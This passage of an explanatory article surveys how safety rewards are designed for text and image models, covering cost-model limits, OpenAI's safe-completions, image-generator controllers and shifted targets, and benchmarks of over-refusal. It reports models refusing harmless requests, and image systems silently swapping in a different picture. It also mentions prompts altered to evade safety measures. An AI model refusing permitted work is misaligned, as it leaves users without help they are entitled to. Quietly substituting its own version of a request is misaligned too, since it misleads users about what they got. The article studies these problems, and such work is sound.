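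For Llama 3.2-3B, the search gave a λ of 0.6. When the model chose among complete responses, smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. The result with 0.6 was the best trade-off of any method that left the model frozen, according to separate reward and cost models. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better.

GPT-4o mini's ratings were less encouraging, as they barely changed whether λ was 0, 0.6 or 2. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o mini was mostly rating general quality, because its helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. λ may also have changed the reward and cost models' scores more than it changed the actual harm. Human ratings could settle the question, but the paper has none.

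LARA limits average cost, as Safe RLHF does, so it also allows safe responses to compensate for harmful ones.

### What a guarantee means when the cost model is wrong

HC-RLHF's guarantee applies only to the cost model's scores. If the cost model gives subtle insults a cost of −3, a policy that writes nothing but subtle insults will pass the safety test. Testing more responses would make the estimate of the average score more precise, but wouldn't correct the cost model's errors. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains, which people trying to get around safety restrictions will not do.

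Cost models can rate safe replies as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model gave an unsafe rating to a reply telling a novelist that picking a lock requires a lockpick and suggesting calling a locksmith. It also gave an unsafe rating to a refusal that described social engineering as dangerous and unethical. The researchers conclude that the model reacts to keywords more than to meaning.

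They also blame the loss, but their argument doesn't apply to the one that Dai and colleagues published. They argue that five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons could push a harmless response's score above zero merely because the other responses are even safer. The published loss includes both responses' labels in every comparison, so ten comparisons come with 20 label terms, and the ratio stays at two to one however many responses there are.

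Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model on safety labels alone, and it agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. They labelled any potentially harmful information as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, so the model follows a stricter policy than many developers would want. Dai and colleagues had found that a classifier worked worse as a training signal. The two teams used different data and models, so it is still unclear which design is better.

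HC-RLHF has a more basic problem, because Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained its cost model only on comparisons and left out the loss terms that use safe/unsafe labels. The remaining loss doesn't tie a cost of zero to the border between safe and unsafe, so "average cost below zero" has no clear meaning in terms of harm. RAD's cost model has the same gap. RAD's limit is relative to the starting model, so it doesn't need a fixed zero, but its percentages of safe responses do.

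A developer who wants a guarantee about harm itself could have people label the held-out responses. If they found no harmful response among 300, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1% for prompts of that kind. This method counts every harmful response, so safe responses can't offset harmful ones. It depends, however, on the labellers applying the content policy correctly. In Dai and colleagues' data, crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 66.53% of the time.

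## What should be rewarded when the request itself is harmful?

When a user asks for something harmful, the output that follows the request most exactly, such as the demeaning poem about a colleague's weight, is also unsafe. A penalty or limit determines how strongly training discourages harmful output, but not what the instruction-following reward should favour in these cases.

A developer can keep scoring the output against the original request and rely on the safety score to outweigh the instruction-following score. They can also give credit for a useful alternative, or replace the harmful request with a safer one and score the output against that. Researchers have tried all three approaches since 2025.

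### The trouble with choosing between answering and refusing

Developers used to train language models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, depending on how harmful the request looked. This made the response depend heavily on the request's wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 two requests about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, both asking for the same details of the battery, current and wiring. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused in one sentence when it opened by asking how to light the charge.

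The request is dual-use, meaning the answer has both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the user could be preparing a firework display or building explosives. The prompt doesn't show which, so a model that can only answer fully or refuse will give one of these users the wrong response.

GPT-5, which OpenAI trained differently, received the engineering version of the request. It declined to give figures, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to write a checklist of questions for suppliers. This answer is less useful to a licensed technician than o3's, but it also gives less help to someone building a bomb.

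### How safe-completions work

GPT-5's training method, safe-completions, has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives each prompt together with the relevant part of the content policy, and chooses one of three kinds of response:

- **Direct answer:** a full response to a harmless request.
- **Safe-completion:** general guidance without operational detail, for a restricted topic.
- **Refusal with redirection:** a polite refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives.

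A judge model removes unsafe responses. The policy then learns to produce the remaining responses, and the reasoning behind them, from the prompt alone.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. Two reward models read the prompt and the final answer, each returns a score from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two. The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score is high if the answer does well on either of two qualities:

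- **Direct helpfulness:** how well the answer does what the user asked.
- **Indirect helpfulness:** how well it serves the user's wellbeing and goals in other ways, through relevant alternatives or a clear, well-reasoned refusal.

The table applies this to the request for a poem mocking a colleague's weight. The scores are invented, and the helpfulness scores are the larger of the two kinds. The last response, which is new, explains the refusal and suggests writing about the colleague's terrible puns instead.

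| Output | Direct | Indirect | Safety | Reward for direct help only | Reward for either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning poem | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Teasing poem with no insults about the body | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Polite text that ignores the request | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Refusal that suggests another subject | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

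If only direct help counts, the refusal with a suggestion earns no more than the bare refusal. Counting indirect help multiplies the reward for the refusal with a suggestion by five. The teasing poem still earns the most, but the refusal with a suggestion would earn more if the suggestion scored above 0.54 for indirect helpfulness. If the reward model scores alternatives too highly, the policy learns to offer them even when it could safely do part of what the user asked.

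Indirect helpfulness matters most when no part of the request is safe to fulfil. Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and a vague set of instructions scores 0.5 for direct helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Its reward is 0.15, higher than the 0.10 for a bare refusal. A refusal with good alternatives earns 0.50, which gives the policy a higher-reward option than partly breaking the rules.

The helpfulness score is no longer an instruction-following reward, because it also rewards responses that don't do what the user asked, such as advice to write about puns. Since it merges both kinds of help into one number, a developer who wants to know whether the policy is following instructions or suggesting alternatives has to record a separate instruction-following score.

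OpenAI changed its content policy on illicit behaviour to suit the method. The old rules were based on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new ones are based on whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier, so they allow a broad overview of how car thieves work but not detailed steps. Intent still matters, so if a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that the rules would otherwise allow.

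### Safe-completions compared with refusals

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. Both versions had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same training data otherwise, but one learned to refuse and the other learned to give safe-completions. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Those models differ in many other ways, so the matched pair is better evidence about the method.

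Automated graders assessed answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. In the matched pair of models, safe-completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left overall safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit activity, but the researchers think most of the added failures were less serious. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

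The graders also rated helpfulness from 1 to 4. On malicious prompts, the model trained with safe-completions scored more than a point higher than the matched model trained to refuse. Part of this gap comes from the rating scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1, safety education 2 and useful alternatives 3, so a model that replaces bare refusals with alternatives is bound to score higher.

The helpfulness averages also leave out every unsafe answer, so they can cover different prompts for each model. Suppose one model responds to ten dual-use prompts with five safe, full answers (rated 4), four unsafe answers and one bare refusal (rated 1). Its average over the six safe responses is 3.5. A second model gives the same five full answers, replaces the four unsafe ones with safe partial answers (rated 3), and adds safety advice to the refusal (rated 2). The second model is safer and gives more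 safe help, but its average is lower, at 3.4.

Human ratings avoid this problem because people compared the two models' answers to the same prompt, whether or not the answers were safe. Three to five reviewers assessed each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts, all on illicit topics. They judged safety for themselves, without seeing OpenAI's content policy.

| Model | Safety training | Share of answers rated safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
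|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | Refusals | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Matched pair | Safe-completions | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | Refusals | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe-completions | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. In the matched pair, helpfulness improved a lot and safety only a little, although the share of answers in the worst safety category fell by a third. This is good evidence that the method makes responses more useful without making them less safe on average. It is weaker evidence about specialised dangers, because the researchers chose reviewers with a strong record on knowledge work, who may not have the expertise to recognise a dangerous detail in a chemistry answer.

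The method also seems to make unsafe answers less harmful. Yuan and colleagues gave the models 620 prompts related to biological risks, and an automated grader rated the severity of each unsafe answer. For o3, 42.7% of unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5. These are very different models, but unsafe answers from the matched pair also shifted towards lower severity. A plausible reason is that a minor breach keeps part of its safety score and a severe one gets zero, so a model that makes mistakes scores higher when they are mild.

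### OpenAI's practice in 2026

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), all the GPT-5 models used safe-completions. OpenAI credits the method for the faster, non-reasoning model's improvement over GPT-4o on requests for illicit advice. The same model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI judged the sexual violations low in severity.

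OpenAI has kept using the term since GPT-5. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the "safe completion rate" as its main measure of responses to difficult prompts. The rate counts responses in which neither the text nor the model's actions break the content policy. A bare refusal passes this test, so the rate doesn't measure indirect helpfulness. OpenAI plots it against helpfulness on legitimate requests, and reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both measures.

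A separate set of tests for agents evaluates their actions as well as their final messages. This would catch an agent that sends a threatening email and then tells the user that it can't help with threats. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, has the same two headings. All these tests measure behaviour, so they don't show that OpenAI still trains its models on the product of the same two scores.

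OpenAI still has its models refuse some requests outright. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests that used adversarial prompts to seek forbidden help with cyberattacks.

Outside testers also expect refusals on some topics. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early variant of the model, with its external biology filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout. Even a partial answer may be too much on a topic like this, and a reward for direct helpfulness has little use.

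### Images: keeping the original request as the target

An image generator on its own can't explain a refusal or suggest an alternative in words. Researchers therefore train it to respond to a harmful prompt with a safe picture, and they must decide how closely that picture should match the prompt.

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, keep the user's prompt as the target. They leave the image generator unchanged and train a small network, here called the controller, to intervene while the generator removes noise. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, it acts at every fifth step:

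1. A separate small network looks at the unfinished image and estimates how unsafe the finished one will be.
2. The generator predicts the noise three times: with no prompt, with the user's prompt, and with a prompt describing unsafe content. The differences show what the user's prompt and the unsafe prompt each add.
3. The controller chooses a strength from 0 to 1 and weakens only what the two prompts add in common.

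For example, if the user's prompt raises one number in the prediction by 0.3 and the unsafe prompt raises it by 0.2, the shared part is 0.2. If one prompt raises the number and the other lowers it, the controller does not adjust it. This is meant to remove nudity from a beach scene while keeping the beach.

The finished image earns the controller this reward:

reward = aesthetic score − unsafe-content score + 0.5 × CLIP match with the original prompt

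The unsafe-content score combines the nudity detector NudeNet with OpenAI's moderation tool. During generation, the controller also receives smaller rewards for lowering the estimated unsafe score, and penalties for strong interventions and for moving far from the image the generator would have made.

When a prompt is harmful, following it more closely improves an image's CLIP match but worsens its unsafe-content score. The table illustrates this with invented scores for three images made in response to a request for a nude figure on a beach. The images are equally attractive, so the aesthetic score makes no difference.

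| Image | Unsafe score | CLIP match | Reward without aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude figure on a beach | 0.9 | 0.33 | −0.735 |
| Clothed figure on a beach | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.040 |
| City street at night | 0.0 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

Safety easily outweighs the CLIP match because the unsafe score can change by almost a full point, while CLIP matches vary by a few hundredths. In Han and Lee's tests with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average CLIP match was 0.33 without the controller and 0.30 with it, which lowered the reward by only 0.015. On this reward alone, the irrelevant street even scores higher than the clothed figure. However, the controller can't easily turn a beach into a street because it can only weaken what the two prompts share. This limit probably does much to keep the picture close to the request.

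The researchers tested the method on 647 harmful prompts not used in training, and on versions of those prompts altered by attack methods to evade safety measures. The table shows the share of images their detectors rated unsafe. SAFREE is an existing method that needs no training.

| Generator | Prompts | No protection | SAFREE | Han and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Original | 41% | 21% | 21% |
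| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Altered | 49% | 20% | 17% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Original | 44% | 23% | 23% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Altered | 52% | 23% | 19% |

The controller matched SAFREE on the original prompts and outperformed it on the altered ones. Part of the gain could have come from exploiting the two detectors used in training, so Han and Lee repeated the test with a third, Q16. For the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 prompts, Q16 flagged 20% of the controller's images as inappropriate, compared with 43% without protection, so the improvement isn't specific to the training detectors.

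Removing the reward for the finished image barely changed safety, but it lowered the average CLIP match from 0.31 to 0.27 and made the images less like real photographs. This experiment removed the aesthetic, safety and CLIP terms together, so it doesn't show how much the CLIP term contributed. Removing the smaller rewards along the way did much more damage to safety, raising the unsafe share for original prompts from 19% to 31%. (The paper gives the full method's share as 19% in this comparison and 21% in the main one.)

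### Images: changing the target

*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) handles harmful prompts without a separate safety model. It uses embeddings from HPSv2, a CLIP-style preference model, to change what the generated image has to match.

To find a direction that represents safety, they average the embeddings of phrases such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo" and subtract the average for phrases such as "pornographic material". They scale the result to a length of 1 and call it v. For a prompt with embedding t, the target is then

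target = t + 0.5v, scaled to length 1, if t · v is below 0, and t otherwise

The reward is the similarity between the image's embedding and the target. The generator still receives the user's original prompt, so it has to learn to produce the safer image when the prompt is harmful.

In a simplified example, each embedding has two numbers. The first stands for safety and the second for how much the content resembles a beach scene, so v is (1, 0). A request for a nude figure on a beach might be (−0.6, 0.8). Adding half of v gives (−0.1, 0.8), which becomes (−0.12, 0.99) after scaling to length 1.

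| Image | Embedding | Match with original prompt | Match with shifted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude figure on a beach | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Clothed figure on a beach | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| City street at night | (1, 0) | −0.60 | −0.12 |

The clothed figure now scores highest, and the irrelevant street scores far below both beach pictures. Unlike Han and Lee's final reward, this one gives pictures a much higher score for keeping the scene.

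The shift has to be large enough for the prompt. A more explicit request at (−0.9, 0.44) would have a shifted target of (−0.67, 0.74). An image matching the request exactly would score 0.93 and the clothed figure 0.74, so the harmful image would still get the higher reward. Kumar and colleagues chose the factor of 0.5 by trying several values and measuring nudity. They warn that factors of 0.8 or more risk overcorrecting.

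Researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and 7,100 harmless prompts about the number, colour and position of objects. On a public set of 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate images, the share of images that the Q16 classifier rated inappropriate fell from 48.9% to 18.07%. It fell from 60.2% to 11.6% for sexual prompts and from 46.3% to 17.3% for violent ones.

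The harmful training prompts were all about nudity, but the reward also contained information about violence, because the phrases that define safety include "a non-violent, non-sexual image" and one that rules out gore and weapons. This may explain the improvement on violence. A variant that defined the direction only by unsafe, sexual phrases supports this explanation. It reduced nudity more, to 15 detected body parts compared with 31 for the main version and 646 for the original model, but 33.43% of its images were inappropriate overall. The paper's abstract gives the 18.07% and the 15 detections side by side, although they come from different versions.

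The score on GenEval, the test of objects and their attributes, rose from 42.08% to 47.83%. Most of that gain came from the harmless training prompts, which resemble the ones in GenEval. Training on nudity prompts alone raised the score only to 44.12%, but this still shows that removing unsafe content didn't damage the skills GenEval measures. The model's FID, a statistical distance from a set of real photographs, worsened from 37.35 to 52.28 on ordinary captions. Kumar and colleagues attribute this mainly to training on generated images and don't consider FID a direct measure of quality.

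Another of their experiments shows why a harmful prompt needs a positive target. They trained a version only on harmful prompts and rewarded it for images that did not match them. Unsafe content almost disappeared, but so did recognisable pictures, and the model produced blurred images that matched no prompt. The model could easily avoid a match without drawing anything useful, just as a text model can be safe by refusing everything. Training with the shifted target reduced unsafe content even further and kept the pictures coherent.

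### Preference training for safe images

A developer can also use DPO to train an image generator on preference pairs. Each pair has a safe and a harmful image for the same prompt, with the safe one marked as better. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2025 method of this kind called Safe-DPO, which is separate from SafeDPO, a method for text.

The pairs define what the model should do with a harmful request. The model can learn to keep the scene if the safe image shows the same beach with a clothed figure, or to ignore the prompt if the safe image shows an unrelated landscape. If every pair contrasts a safe image with a harmful one, the data never show which of two safe images is closer to the request. A developer who wants the model to learn that distinction needs some pairs in which both images are safe and one is closer to the request.

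Kumar and colleagues criticise preference training for relying on a fixed set of images. As the model changes, it may produce new kinds of unsafe images that the preference pairs don't cover. Their method instead scores the model's latest images throughout training. It is unclear from their figures how much this matters. They report an overall inappropriate rate of 19.82% for Safe-DPO, close to the 18.07% for their own method, but they give no figures for two of the seven categories, and the rates for the other five are all higher than 19.82%. Their count of nude body parts for Safe-DPO comes from a different version of Stable Diffusion.

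### What counts as following a changed instruction

With a shifted target, a high reward no longer means that the image follows the user's instruction. In the simplified example, the clothed figure scores 0.99 against the shifted target and 0.80 against the words the user wrote. The higher score measures how well the image follows the developer's substitute request. That is a reasonable training signal, but a developer who reported it as prompt fidelity would overstate how often users get what they ask for. Han and Lee's CLIP score still measures how well the image matches the original prompt, and their unsafe-content score is available separately.

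SafeDiffusion-R1 has no separate safety score, so it depends on recognising harmful prompts, as Wang and colleagues' judge does. In its main version, the phrases that define "unsafe" are all sexual, so a request to draw an overweight colleague as a pig at a trough might be classed as safe. The target would then stay the same, and the reward would not penalise the insult. A detector that examines the finished image can catch such cases if it covers that kind of harm.

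Users may also not know that the target has changed. A text model trained with safe-completions can explain what it left out and why, and its reward encourages this. An image generator trained on a shifted target returns a different picture without comment, so the user may take it for an ordinary mistake and keep rewording the prompt. The application around the generator could add a notice if it could detect the substitution, which it could do by comparing the image with both the original prompt and the shifted target. A much better match with the shifted target would suggest that the generator has changed the request.

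## When does a safety reward make a model fail harmless requests?

A safety reward can also change how a model responds to harmless requests. Suppose a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. The correct answer is harmless, so it should get a safety score of 1.0, the same as a refusal, and the instruction-following score should determine which response gets the higher reward. But a scorer that reacts to the word "kill" might give the answer a safety score of 0.1. These scores are invented for illustration.

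| Output | h | s | Equal-weight sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, scored correctly | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Answer, scored as dangerous because of "kill" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

If a harmless answer gets too low a safety score, training can favour refusing the request, which leads to over-refusal. When the two rewards have equal weight, this happens only if the answer's safety score falls below 0.2. When safety has 80% of the weight, it happens below 0.8, so smaller scoring errors can cause over-refusal.

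Over-refusal can also occur when the safety scores are right. For prompts tagged as risky, Llama 2's rule rewards only safety. If the system wrongly tags the Python question as risky, the answer and the refusal both earn 1.0, so the reward doesn't favour answering.

The safety score can't show that a model is refusing harmless requests, because a refusal contains nothing harmful. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that the guardrail classifier Llama Guard 3 correctly labels a refusal "safe", so it can't detect over-refusal. Developers have to test for it separately by giving the model harmless requests.

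### Text models

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions, such as where to buy a can of coke, that resemble dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast in *XSTest*. They tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its original system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. The model fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. For example, it would not explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, although its reply mentioned that this was a game.

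Without the system prompt, the same model fully refused 14% of the harmless questions and partly refused 15.6%, so both the prompt and the model's training contributed to the refusals. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Mistral 7B refused almost none, but it fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe questions.

Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting". If "killing" appears mostly in dangerous requests during safety training, a model may learn to refuse any request containing the word. They could not check this because Meta had not published the training data.

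*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) generated such prompts automatically. One language model rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones, and three others voted on whether each result was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. Llama 2 70B refused 96.0% of the hard set, Llama 3 70B 37.7% and Llama 3.1 70B 3.0%. Gemini's refusal rate rose from 9.7% for version 1.0 Pro to 88.0% for 1.5 Pro, while the model became safer. Refusal rates would be far lower in ordinary use, because the researchers chose hard prompts that models tended to refuse.

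All those models are now out of date. In August 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six newer models on the same prompts, as well as on FalseReject (a more recent set of harmless prompts) and HarmBench (a set of harmful prompts). The table shows the share of prompts refused. Opus 5 has two rows because a separate classifier blocks some requests before the model can finish an answer.

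| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench hard set (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, written refusals only | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Opus 5, including blocked requests | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
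| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |

XSTest is now too easy to show differences between these models, but over-refusal persists on harder prompts. The classifier accounts for 73.7% of Opus 5's refusals on the hard set, and retraining the model with a better reward would not remove those refusals.

Benchmarks of finished products are therefore weak evidence about the effects of rewards. The clearest evidence that safety training can cause over-refusal is still an experiment by Mu and colleagues, in which an early reward model led the policy to refuse every harmless request in the test.

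How researchers count refusals also affects the results. Searching for phrases such as "I cannot" gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8% across all of Jordan's prompts, compared with 20.9% when two judge models read the replies. The model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered.

Words for groups of people can also trigger refusals of harmless prompts. A safety reward that encourages these refusals fails the people it is meant to protect. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. The related Llama 3 8B refused to reply to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory.

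### Image generators

For images, *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 harmful ones, all written with language models. The prompts cover nine categories, including violence, privacy and copyright. The researchers tested five systems on the harmful prompts and on 1,800 of the harmless ones. A response to a harmful prompt counted as safe if the system refused or if at least two of three judge models classified the image as harmless.

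| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, through its developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal. They probably calculated it from separate results for each type of harm, because the averages in the table give only 0.70. DALL-E 3's developer interface weakens the pattern, since it was safer than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro but refused fewer harmless prompts.

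These results do not isolate the effect of a safety reward because the researchers tested whole services, which filter the prompt, the finished image or both. They excluded methods that retrain the generator. DALL-E 3 refused almost three times as many harmless prompts through ChatGPT as through the developer interface, and the researchers suspect that ChatGPT's filters are stricter. A reward based on the same filters might repeat their mistakes, but the researchers did not test this. All five systems date from 2023 or 2024 and are no longer current.

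Some of the refusals made the services less useful without making them safer. For prompts about illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless ones and 58.4% of the harmful ones, and DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT also refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. In one pair of prompts, a request for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling led to a refusal, while a request for a realistic picture of smugglers planning their routes did not.

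Cheng and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the harmless prompts before sending them to the generator. For prompts about illegal activities, refusals by DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. For sexual content, refusals fell from 36.5% to 7%, and 66.2% of the rewritten prompts kept their meaning. Adding a harmless context, such as an educational purpose, usually preserved a prompt's meaning, while replacing sensitive words often changed it.

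Like training on a shifted target, rewriting can therefore turn a visible refusal into a less visible failure to follow the prompt.

### Google's suspension of Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app refused some harmless requests and produced the wrong picture for others. Users complained about historically inaccurate images that showed people of various ethnicities and often left out white people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Google suspended Gemini's images of people on 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature. The next day, a senior vice president apologised on the company's blog (Raghavan, 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*).

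Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes the two causes Google gave. Google had tried to make Gemini show a range of people, but its attempt "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious" over time and refused prompts that were not offensive. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024) adds that Google had fine-tuned the feature to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures of real people.

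Google did not say whether a reward model was involved, and fine-tuning does not require one. Outside explanations focused on the prompt. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* suggests that hidden instructions led Gemini to alter requests before passing them to a separate image generator, Imagen 2, but notes that Google had not confirmed this. An article in the AI Incident Database compares the behaviour to a 2022 OpenAI technique that added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without showing them. Tests by the research institute Brookings suggested that DALL-E did something similar, but they are not evidence about Gemini.

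If altered prompts were the cause, Imagen 2 may have followed the prompts it was given, and only a fidelity score that compared its output with the user's original words would have shown the failure.

A badly designed reward could cause the same failure. Suppose a developer rewards images on every prompt by adding two scores, one for fidelity to the prompt and one for the variety of people shown. For a portrait of the American founding fathers, an accurate picture might score 0.9 for fidelity and 0.1 for variety, a total of 1.0. A picture with a range of ethnicities might score 0.5 and 0.9, a total of 1.4, so training would favour the inaccurate picture.

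The variety score makes sense for a prompt like "a teacher in a classroom", which leaves the person's appearance open. It should not apply when the prompt or the historical setting determines who appears. For example, "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Google's examples in 9to5Google's *Google explains how it got Gemini image generation ‘wrong’*, states the person's race.

### Audio

*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested over-refusal in 12 audio language models. Its recordings combine speech that sounds harmful with background sounds that make it harmless. For example, an instruction to hit someone harder is alarming on its own but ordinary during a boxing lesson. People who checked a sample judged 92.0% of the speech harmful on its own and 95.3% of the full recordings harmless.

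Every model refused some of the harmless recordings, from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Adding a written description of the background reduced the average refusal rate of every model, which suggests that the models had made too little use of the background sounds. Telling models to reason about the whole scene first also reduced refusals, from 43.0% to 18.0% for GPT-Audio and from 31.2% to 5.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Yang and colleagues caution that this may not preserve safety on harmful recordings.

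The benchmark's combined scores imply that Qwen2-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the least and most cautious models, each refused about 83% of the harmful recordings, which contain the same speech without the background. Gemini's additional refusals of harmless recordings therefore brought no clear gain in safety. But Qwen2-Audio may have refused fewer harmless recordings partly because it recognized the words poorly over the background.

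These models take recordings as input and respond to them, so the results apply only indirectly to models that generate speech and sound effects. A speech generator trained with a safety reward that scores only the words might refuse to voice a villain's threat in a radio play, but this benchmark does not test that.

### Different standards of offence

Whether a refusal is a mistake depends on the content policy. The OVERT benchmark counts educational use of copyrighted material as harmless, but some companies prefer to avoid all copyrighted material. The ratings from OVERT's judge models also did not always match its labels. On copyright prompts labeled harmless, the judge models gave Imagen 3 a harmful-content rate of 21.0%.

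Standards also vary with culture, age and use. A swastika is a religious symbol in a Hindu or Buddhist temple and a hate symbol on a neo-Nazi poster. A gory illustration may suit a horror novel for adults but not a reading app for young children, and a nude figure that breaks a social network's rules may be essential in an anatomy textbook. Averaging annotators' ratings hides such differences. If half of them give a picture a safety score of 0 and the other half give it 1, the average is 0.5, a score that no annotator gave.

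One solution is a safety scorer that takes a written policy as input, like the text policy graders described earlier. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* describes such a classifier for images. The researchers tested it with five policies not used in training, ranging from permissive to zero tolerance, each with examples of safe and unsafe content. The most permissive policy allows horror art and artistic nudity but forbids credible threats against a specific person. The next most permissive forbids extreme gore meant only to shock but allows extreme gore in news, medical and fictional contexts.

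To use such a classifier as a reward, a developer would have to give the policy to the generator as well. Suppose the horror illustration has a safety score of 0.9 under the policy for adults and 0.2 under the policy for children. If the generator can't tell which policy applies, and training uses both equally, its average reward for the illustration is 0.55 for either audience. The generator may then be too cautious for adults and too permissive for children. The developer would also need some fixed rules so that a customer could not write a policy that allows serious harm.

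Tests of over-refusal need the same flexibility. Cheng and colleagues show that changing the instructions for writing the test prompts can adapt their test to a stricter policy, such as one that allows copyrighted works only if the author has died. A company can then measure how often a model refuses requests that the company's own rules allow.

### Is the trade-off necessary?

Models that refuse more harmful requests usually refuse more harmless ones too. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two refusal rates. The newer models show the same pattern in Jordan's results, where the correlation between refusals on OR-Bench's hard set and on HarmBench is 0.94 counting only written refusals, or 0.89 counting Opus 5's blocked requests too.

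These correlations don't show that safety requires over-refusal. Both measures are refusal rates, so a general tendency to refuse raises both. A model can also respond safely to a harmful request without refusing, but these measures don't count that as safe.

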